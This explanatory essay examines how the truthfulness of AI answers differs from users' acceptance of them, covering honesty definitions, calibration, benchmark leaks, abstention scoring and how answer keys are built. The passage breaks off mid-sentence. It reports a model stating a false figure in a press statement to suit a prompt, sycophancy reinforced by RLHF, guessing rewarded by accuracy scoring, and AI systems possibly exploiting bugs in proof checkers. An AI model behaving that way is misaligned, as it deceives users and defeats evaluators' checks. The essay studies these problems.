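# Truthfulness and user acceptance of AI answers: whether they can be separated and how each is measured

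## What it means for an answer to be true and for it to be accepted

An AI system's answer is true if it matches the facts, and it is accepted if the person reading it takes it as correct. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about medicine, law and schoolwork for readers who often cannot check the answers. Some of these answers sound right but are false, and these are usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students in a hard exam, who guess when they are uncertain and produce something plausible.

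Researchers measure truth with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key (the set of answers that count as correct). They measure acceptance, or something close to it, with user ratings, votes between two answers, and questionnaires about trust. People often read the results of these acceptance measures as if they measured truth.

### Truthfulness and its neighbours

Truthfulness is how often a model's claims match the facts, whatever the model or the reader believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, take a deliberately thin view of truth, on which the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They leave out the reason why a system made a statement, and they leave out how any particular listener reacts to it. They then set truthfulness beside two related properties:

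- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state any number of falsehoods. These are absolute definitions, but real systems have each property to a degree, and a measured truth rate is the share of a system's claims that are true.

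A model is honest when it says what it represents as true. Whether LLMs have beliefs is contested, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. One test item asks about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked neutrally, but writes "4%" in a press statement because the prompt favors a low number. Its belief is correct, but the press statement is dishonest. If the model's consistent answer were 4% and it also wrote 4% in the press statement, it would be honest but wrong.

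Some documents swap the meanings of "truthfulness" and "honesty." Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists "truthful" among the traits it wants in the model and explains it as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which is honesty in the sense above. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 the same company described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information, which is truthfulness.

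Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model attaches "70%" to each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right, it is perfectly calibrated, but thirty of its answers are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives lower bounds on how often a model that predicts facts in a calibrated way must hallucinate, even under ideal conditions. A calibrated model can also mislead readers if they never see its confidence. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model asked when the steam engine was invented can internally assign 60% to its answer and still state it without qualification. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses the term "epistemic honesty" for asserting things in proportion to one's justification for them. By that standard, stating a lucky guess as plain fact is dishonest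 even though the guess is correct.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of its valid ones. This would make it more truthful but much less useful.

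*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls usefulness in this sense informativeness and scores it separately from truthfulness. Its benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer is truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement, so abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know) counts as truthful, and a model that replies "No comment" to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, which is informative but false.

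A true answer can also leave someone with a false belief. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had an accident, and the model replies that the car passed its last inspection. If the car did pass, the reply is true, but the buyer may wrongly conclude that it has never had an accident. Anthropic addresses this separately under "non-deceptive", which rules out misleading people through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Evans and colleagues include it in what they call broad truthfulness, but their own standard covers only narrow truthfulness because nobody can specify the broad kind precisely enough to check it. That seems a reasonable choice for measurement, but it means a reader can accept an answer that meets the standard and still be misinformed.

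### What counts as accepting an answer

A user accepts an answer when they take it to be correct. Researchers can't observe acceptance directly, so they infer it from what users say, how confident they report being, or what they do next.

Philosophers often use the word "acceptance" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular action. For example, someone about to climb a ladder checks it, and at some point stops checking and climbs. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's version, a person believes from the start that the ladder is stable but, because so much is at stake, does not accept this until after a closer look. AI users do the same when they believe a chatbot's figure for a drug dose but read the leaflet anyway. In the wide sense of acceptance, what users say they believe and what they do are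 both evidence of it, and the two can differ.

The simplest form of acceptance is *stated belief*, where the user says whether a claim is true. One question is not enough to measure it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compares participants' stance and the strength of their belief before and after they read an AI answer. In one tally, participants switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of cases. In another 28.7%, they kept their stance and held it more strongly after the AI agreed with them, which a count of changed minds would not include. Belief is even harder to judge from records of real conversations. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on real-world use of LLMs, classify a reply such as "That makes sense" as "unknown", since a person can say it without any conviction.

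*Confidence* measures acceptance as a number instead of a yes or no. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. In a made-up example of this method, the model assigns 0.46 to its own answer, and a reader who sees only the explanation says 0.95. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish this reader from one who says 0.55.

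*Following advice* is acceptance in behaviour, which researchers call reliance. One measure is the weight of advice, or how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who values a flat at 200,000, hears 300,000 from the model and settles on 250,000 has moved halfway. Agreement with the AI is weaker evidence of reliance, because a user who would have chosen the same answer unaided also agrees. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer. None of these measures shows whether people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

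A person can *prefer one answer to another* while believing both or neither, and may vote for one because of its tone or layout. The vote ranks the two answers but doesn't set a standard for counting either as correct.

*General trust* is an attitude to the system as a whole. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both claimed to measure it. XAI is explainable AI, research on making a system's decisions understandable. In the first experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. "Trust" meant the share of cases in which they followed the machine's judgment, and explanations raised it. In the second, people worked with an algorithm for university admissions. "Trust" meant a questionnaire score, and a more explanatory interface did not change it. The results look contradictory only because the experiments used the same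 word for different measures. The paper also cites an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Trust in a source and reliance on it can differ in either direction. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who considered human teaching staff highly credible but relied on them little, and who trusted AI less but relied on it heavily. The finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is decent evidence that people reason this way but doesn't show how many do. It is still enough to show that a trust score is a poor measure of what a user does with a particular answer.

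### The four cases

Crossing truth with acceptance gives four possibilities.

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is true | The model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user writes it on a quiz sheet. | The model explains that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, and the user goes on believing the grandmother who said it does. |
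| The answer is false | The model gives the wrong closing time for a swimming pool, and the user arrives at a locked door. | The model promises seven years of bad luck for a broken mirror, and the user laughs. |

Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives an example of over-reliance in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented cases that they had believed were correct. Under-reliance attracts less attention, perhaps because it doesn't lead to fines, but users who reject correct answers lose the benefit of them.

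The table simplifies what both the model and the user can do. A model can abstain, which leaves no claim to accept. A user can suspend judgement, but a study that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" forces that user into one of the columns. Below, "rejected" means "not accepted" and includes suspended judgement.

### Why two totals are not enough

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, and two users read all of them.

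| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 80 |
| False answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 8 |
| All answers accepted | 88 | 88 |
| False acceptance rate | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |
| False trust | 16/88 = 18% | 8/88 = 9% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of false answers that a user accepts. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are false. Both rates are twice as high for user A as for user B, even though the model is right 80% of the time for both users and each user accepts 88% of its answers.

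The totals limit how well or badly a user can do. Anyone who accepts 88 answers when only 80 are true must accept at least 8 false ones, so user B has done as well as possible with that number of acceptances. The worst possible user would accept all 20 false answers and 68 of the true ones, for a false acceptance rate of 100% and false trust of 23%. A user who accepted 88% of answers regardless of truth would accept 17 or 18 false ones on average, so user A, who accepted 16, did barely better than that. All of these users fit a truth rate of 80% and an acceptance rate of 88%, so telling them apart requires a record of whether each answer was true and whether the user accepted it.

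The two error figures also behave differently when the model changes. Say a better model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and user A goes on accepting 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones. That makes 855 true and 40 false acceptances. False trust falls from 18% to about 4.5%, although user A has become no better at spotting a falsehood, and the false acceptance rate is still 80%. So a drop in false trust may be entirely the model's doing. (How well a user tells true answers from false ones, and how readily the same user says "correct" to anything, are different quantities again and have their own statistics.)

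### Three senses of "separate"

Whether truth and acceptance can be separated depends on which of three things one means.

Truth and acceptance are separate in concept if they can differ, and the table of four cases shows that they can. Some philosophers hold that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, a norm that ties belief to truth. But a false belief counts as a mistake under this norm only because people can believe false things. A more serious objection is that truth, as anyone scores it, is a kind of agreement among the people who write the answer keys, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that people request truth from AI more often than any other trait but mean different things by it. Even if all of this is right, what the key's writers agreed on can still differ from what a given reader accepts.

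Truth and acceptance are separate *in measurement* if one can be scored without the other. Lin and colleagues scored answers for truth without asking whether they would convince any user, and a chatbot company can count approving ratings without an answer key. Scoring them separately is easy, but it leaves no way to connect the two totals above. To learn whether users accept true answers more often than false ones, a researcher has to score both truth and acceptance on the same answers.

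Truth and acceptance are separate *by intervention* if changing one can leave the other where it was. Experiments can test this, and one by Steyvers and colleagues is a clear case. They had models write explanations that varied in length and expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so the result applies to readers who have little to go on except the explanation, as is common for people asking a chatbot. When the researchers instead matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Changing how an explanation is written can therefore weaken or strengthen the link between acceptance and truth. A test in the opposite direction would keep the style fixed, swap a true answer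 for a false one, and see whether acceptance drops. If it does not, those readers are responding to something other than truth.

In practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ties truth and acceptance together, because it trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The answers are scored by a reward model, a second model that predicts those ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward model inherits raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. How much this contributes to models' tendency to agree with users is less settled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often insufficient to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

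## Benchmarks that score answers against a key

A benchmark can score the truth of a model's answers without involving users. A researcher asks the model questions, a grader (a person or a second model) compares each reply with an answer key, and the score is the share of replies that match. If the key lists "1969" and the model replies "the summer of 1969", a sensible grader marks it correct. Answer keys contain errors and graders make mistakes, but even if both were perfect, the score would depend on how the researcher poses the questions and how much credit "I don't know" earns.

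### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021) tests whether language models repeat false claims they learned from human text, such as the claim that broken mirrors bring bad luck. These are called *imitative falsehoods*. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Larger models were expected to do worse because they imitate human text better, and in 2021 they generally did. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The most capable models now tend to score highest, partly because developers train models to be truthful after the initial training on text.

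The benchmark reasonably counts "No comment" as truthful, because marking it wrong would give an admission of ignorance the same score as the false claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

### Passing without seeing the question

TruthfulQA's default form asks for free-text answers, but many researchers used a multiple-choice version with one correct option and four or five false ones. The options came from the reference answers for the free-text version. Lin and colleagues had included paraphrases among these so that a grader could recognise the same claim in different words. In the multiple-choice version, the paraphrases let a test-taker rule out options without knowing the answer. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one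 option can be correct, so both must be false. Another way to guess the answer is to pick the option least like the others.

A decision tree that combines these tricks and never sees the question could in theory reach 79.6% on a sample of 256 questions. Random guessing gets 22.4%, and GPT-4 scored 60% when it came out. The 79.6% figure is based on hand-labelled questions and may be slightly too high. A working version that used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks reached 66.6%.

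In January 2025 Lin and colleagues released a new version that pairs each correct answer with a single false one, and they tested models on both versions. A model that exploited the paraphrases should do better with more options to compare, but nearly every model did better with two. So the models they tested had probably not exploited the flaw much.

The two-option version has its own flaw, which is that an answer's style partly reveals whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell the true answers from the false ones in its 790 pairs (27 of the 817 questions have no suitable false answer). Its only inputs were six numbers for each answer, measuring features such as length, hedging and the number of negations, so it had no access to the questions or to what the answers meant. It was right 68.9%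 of the time, where chance is 50%.

They also report an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two true answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false".

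Most of the leak comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a word like "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. This is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, because the right response to a question that assumes a myth is often to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues repaired the benchmark by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the stylistic difference and refitting the classifier, until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then put back any pair that didn't push the AUC over that limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the same six features give an AUC of 0.528.

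The leak makes earlier scores harder to interpret, but not worthless. It shows that a model could beat chance by 19 points on style alone, not that any model did. Fourteen open-weight models rank in nearly the same order on the 476 pairs as on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915), so comparing the truthfulness of two models is safer than claiming how truthful either one is.

Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to choose between the two answers without seeing the question and got 83% right. But a language model can also use facts from its earlier training. If those include the fact that cracking your knuckles is harmless, it can pick the true sentence without the question. The six-feature classifier has no such facts to use, so its lower score of 68.9% is clearer evidence of a leak.

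The six features distinguish correct from incorrect answers more reliably in other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot hallucinated answers, those answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA.

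TruthfulQA has also become a poor measure of improvement. Researchers had reported gains of 10 to 30 points from methods that adjust how a model chooses words as it writes, but mostly on models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Sun (2026) points out that instruction-tuned models already score 61–76% without these methods. Sun tested 15 methods on five models with stricter controls, and no word-by-word method improved scores on the full benchmark by a statistically significant amount.

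### Scoring a model that can decline to answer

Suppose a model faces N questions, gets C right and W wrong, and abstains on the rest. There are several ways to turn this into a score:

- Accuracy is C/N, the share of all questions that it gets right.
- Coverage is (C + W)/N, the share that it attempts.
- Selective accuracy is C/(C + W), the share of attempted questions that it gets right.
- The hallucination rate is usually W/N or W/(C + W), depending on whether abstentions count in the total.

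A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has an accuracy of 60%, a coverage of 70% and a selective accuracy of 86%. Its hallucination rate is 10% if the definition counts all questions and 14% if it counts only those the model answered, so hallucination rates from different benchmarks are often not comparable.

The first three are related by C/N = (C + W)/N × C/(C + W). Overall accuracy equals coverage times selective accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model answered many questions badly or a few questions well. The numbers also depend on whether the test lets a model decline to answer. *FINCUTBENCH* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bank of 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts and uses it both ways. The main test requires the model to choose an option, and a supplementary test lets it say that it doesn't know.

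Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 such questions and has no idea about the rest. If it has to answer every question, it guesses about 15 of the other 60 correctly and scores about 55%. If it can abstain and does so on all 60, its accuracy falls to 40% and its selective accuracy rises from about 55% to 100%, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

When a model gives a confidence with each answer, a researcher can choose the coverage afterwards. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) sets out the standard method. The researcher picks a confidence cut-off, counts every answer below it as an abstention, and computes the coverage and the *selective risk*, which is the share of the remaining answers that are wrong (one minus selective accuracy). Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 traces a risk–coverage curve. The risk falls as coverage shrinks if the model's confidence is informative;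 otherwise the curve stays flat, and abstaining reduces coverage without reducing risk. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, with lower values being better.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report plain accuracy, which scores an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that this scoring helps hallucinations persist. Because any guess has some chance of being right, a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

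Their paper first explains why models are unsure of so much. Take an easier task than answering, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors, from a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Now consider an error that slips past this cut-off. It makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, at least twice as much. From this Kalai and colleagues prove that

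error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. Both of the subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and nothing about a person's name reveals the date. A model that never saw the date can't sort the true claim from the false ones, so it will generate false ones.

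"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its initial training. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound assumes a calibrated model with no further training, so it doesn't imply that a finished product must hallucinate. A finished product can abstain if its developers have a reason to let it.

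The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. Give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1 − p)L

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better when p > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t and solve for L, and the penalty is L = t/(1 − t).

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and gives plain accuracy, while t = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and t = 0.9 a penalty of 9. Giving credit of t for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentives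 and is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

If a benchmark only adds penalties, the model still doesn't know how its answers will be scored. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring inside the question. To test whether open rubrics change what a developer would want to build, they tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives results without any stated rubric. The wrong and abstained columns are calculated from the two scores they report (accuracy, and the score with a penalty of 1), so they can be off by about a point.

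| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with safeguard | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| GPT-5 with safeguard | 42% | 14% | 44% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Grok 4 with safeguard | 36% | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguard | 34% | 20% | 46% | 63% |

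The safeguard lowers both errors and accuracy for every model, and cuts errors by two thirds or more for three of them. A company that picks its model by accuracy would leave the safeguard out. Ranking the models by accuracy also puts Claude Opus 4.5 last, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, even though it is right slightly more often than either when it does answer.

With open rubrics, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions forbid abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The models also proved overconfident under these rubrics. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

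Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They don't think adding a few hallucination tests is enough, because developers will keep tuning their models to the main benchmarks. This account of incentives seems right, but the experiment shows only that the scoring changes which system looks better. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers optimizing for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics by following the stated stakes and still guess freely when a user states none.

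### What recent models score

SimpleQA is still hard for models working from memory, but GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1%. About 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty, so there is little room for improvement. Test builders have responded by cleaning up old questions and writing harder ones. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, adds an Arabic version of SimpleQA Verified. The same project dropped 5.3% of the items in its 15 Arabic benchmark sets after three LLM judges all flagged them as flawed.

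*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers in conversation with harder questions, starting from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited source in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number the judge could check. For code, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

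| Model | Hallucination rate from memory | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 64.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Reasoner) | 76.8% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | – |

The models in the table date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced several of them. The percentages may go out of date sooner than the kinds of error. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that the source didn't support also fell, from 83.9%, but only to 29.5%. With search, the model nearly always cited a real paper, but the paper often didn't support the claim. Search didn't reduce hallucinations in code, where 29.0% of the model's responses contained one with search and 25.7% without.

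The rates look alarming partly because Fan and colleagues measure whether the cited source supports a claim, which is a stricter test than whether the claim is true. If a model correctly describes how a drug works but cites an invented reference, the claim counts as a hallucination, so a 60% hallucination rate does not mean that 60% of the model's claims are false.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) needs no answer key because it asks about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made more than 60,000 fake concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Octave of Florian", by recombining parts of real ones, and threw out any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Any description a model gives of such a concept is false by construction, so the hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model fails to abstain.

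Across six small open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether a fake concept exists and 33.4% when it asked what the concept means. Models seem more likely to accept a fake concept when the question assumes it exists. Gemma 3 (12B) hallucinated on 73.3% of questions, Mistral 7B on 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 (7B) on 9.1% and Llama 3.1 (8B) on 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on fake concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate can mean that a model can tell fake concepts from real ones or just that it declines to answer more often.

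It is also unclear whether every answer in this test is an invention. The fake term "levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines a real drug with a real skin condition, so a model that explains it as a rash caused by the drug may only be interpreting the words sensibly. This objection is weaker for a made-up festival or election.

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller test with 350 short questions and found that models usually abstained on invented artworks and papers but struggled more with obscure real ones. They hypothesize that an obscure paper leaves enough trace in the training data to make an attempt worthwhile, but too little to get the details right. This fits the incentive argument, since a guess can score only if the paper exists. The pattern isn't universal, though, because some small models in PhantomBench had low abstention rates.

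### Which errors would a reader believe?

These scores don't measure whether people would believe the wrong answers. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. One makes ten absurd mistakes, such as naming Juneau as the most populous city in the United States, and the other gives ten dates that are each a year or two off. A typical reader would probably catch most of the absurd mistakes but few of the wrong dates.

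TruthfulQA comes closest to testing believable errors, because Lin and colleagues picked falsehoods that some people already believe. People scored 94% on it, which suggests that most of them would reject most of these falsehoods when simply asked. An answer key can't show whether they would still do so after reading a fluent paragraph in favour of one. HalluHard's two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a reader would notice them. A reader can discover that a cited paper doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The two graduate students who checked about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours.

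The wording of AI answers currently gives readers little warning of errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but so few answers were hedged that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, little better than chance (0.5). These figures describe the text of the answers and do not show how much attention readers pay to hedges.

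Penalizing wrong answers doesn't measure whether users believe them either. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the setting, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The right penalty also depends on whether the reader believes the error. If a model makes ten errors, a penalty of 3 points each takes off 30 points whether its users believe one of them or nine.

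## Where answer keys come from and whether they escape human agreement

A score against an answer key is only as good as the key, and people write the keys. This leads to an argument that truth and acceptance can't be separated after all:

1. People write every answer key, and they fill it with answers that they accept.
2. A model's score against the key therefore measures how often the model agrees with the key's authors.
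3. So a truth score is just an acceptance score from a different audience.

If the argument is sound, the false acceptance rate would only measure how often users accept answers that a few annotators reject.

### Philosophers who tie truth to people

Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the truth is the opinion that everyone who investigates will ultimately agree on. William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), described the true as whatever is expedient in our way of thinking, in the long run and on the whole. Richard Rorty, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), saw no need for a notion of truth beyond what our peers will let us get away with saying.

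Only Rorty's version gives the argument much support. Peirce meant agreement among everyone who investigates for long enough, and he expected them to converge because a reality independent of their opinions would lead them to the same answer. Two annotators with a web browser don't meet that standard, so on Peirce's view they can agree and still be wrong. James's test is whether a belief serves people well, and a belief that everyone shares can still serve them badly.

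Realists reply that a claim's truth depends on what the world is like, and that agreement is at best evidence of it. Some number of people stood on London Bridge at noon on 1 May 1850, though nobody counted them and no inquiry will ever find the number. Peirce anticipated such cases and answered that enough investigation would settle any meaningful question, which is hard to believe about the bridge. Rorty has a better answer in *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985). He argues that when we say a well-justified belief may not be true, we only mean that somebody may come up with a better idea.

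A realist could still accept the argument about benchmarks, because answer keys might record only opinion even if there are facts about everything. Whether answer keys record only opinion depends on how people make them.

### How people make keys

| Kind of key | What settles the verdict | Does a reader judge the answer being graded? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent annotators | Two people who answer the question separately | Only whether it matches the key |
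| Expert labels | A specialist who checks a claim against the literature | Yes |
| Referees | Mathematicians who read a finished proof | Yes |
| Unit tests | A program that runs the model's code | No |
| Formal proofs | A program that checks every step | No |
| Resolved forecasts | The event itself | Only whether the event fits the question's terms |

SimpleQA's answer key comes from independent annotators. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had one annotator write a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. Another annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. They then gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person, whose answers matched the key 94.4% of the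 time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were due to mistakes by the grading model, 13 to mistakes by the third person, and 28 to faulty items, which led to the estimate that about 3% of items are faulty.

Agreement is good evidence here because the annotators worked separately. Two people who made up the date an album went gold would almost never choose the same day, so when their answers match, they have probably found the same record. That record can still be wrong. Wikipedia is a source for about 80% of the questions, and two annotators who copy the same Wikipedia error will agree. Requiring a second website helps, unless that site copied Wikipedia too. But the annotators finished the key before later models took the test, so a fluent answer from one of those models could not have persuaded them.

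When referees grade the answers, the score comes close to measuring human acceptance. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a test called First Proof, in which two or three referees read each AI system's solution to a hard mathematics problem and graded it on a scale from essentially flawless to rejected. If a referee misses a gap in an elegant proof, the test records the referee's acceptance as truth. Some training experiments similarly take labels from people who read a text without a time limit (the QuALITY dataset) and treat them as the truth when scoring people who barely saw it.

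Unit tests don't depend on persuasion, because code passes or fails however well the model explains it. Formal proofs go further, because they can be checked without a key of answers that people already accept. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark came out. A model has to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the main run, proving one conjecture and disproving another with a counterexample.

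People still have to translate each problem into Lean, and a mistranslation would give a model credit for proving the wrong statement. AI systems translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI is still seeking expert review of those. Formal checking can also take a great deal of work. For a different Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of unsolved problems that doesn't use Lean, partly because AI systems might exploit bugs in it. A program screens those solutions, and a mathematician then confirms them.

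A forecast doesn't need an answer key at the time the model makes it. If a model says on Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain in Leeds on Friday, Friday's rain gauge reading provides the answer, whatever anyone believed on Monday. People choose the gauge and decide how much water counts as rain, but the amount that falls doesn't depend on their agreement.

So the first premise isn't true of every answer key, because people always supply the questions and the criteria for success but not always the answers.

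### Reopening disputed labels

Expert labels deserve more suspicion, because the expert reads the claim being graded. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these labels are in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source.

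The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. There were about four planted errors for every sound claim, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. That ratio and their score imply that the specialists let through between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. They were working in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called *audit-then-score*, which works as follows:

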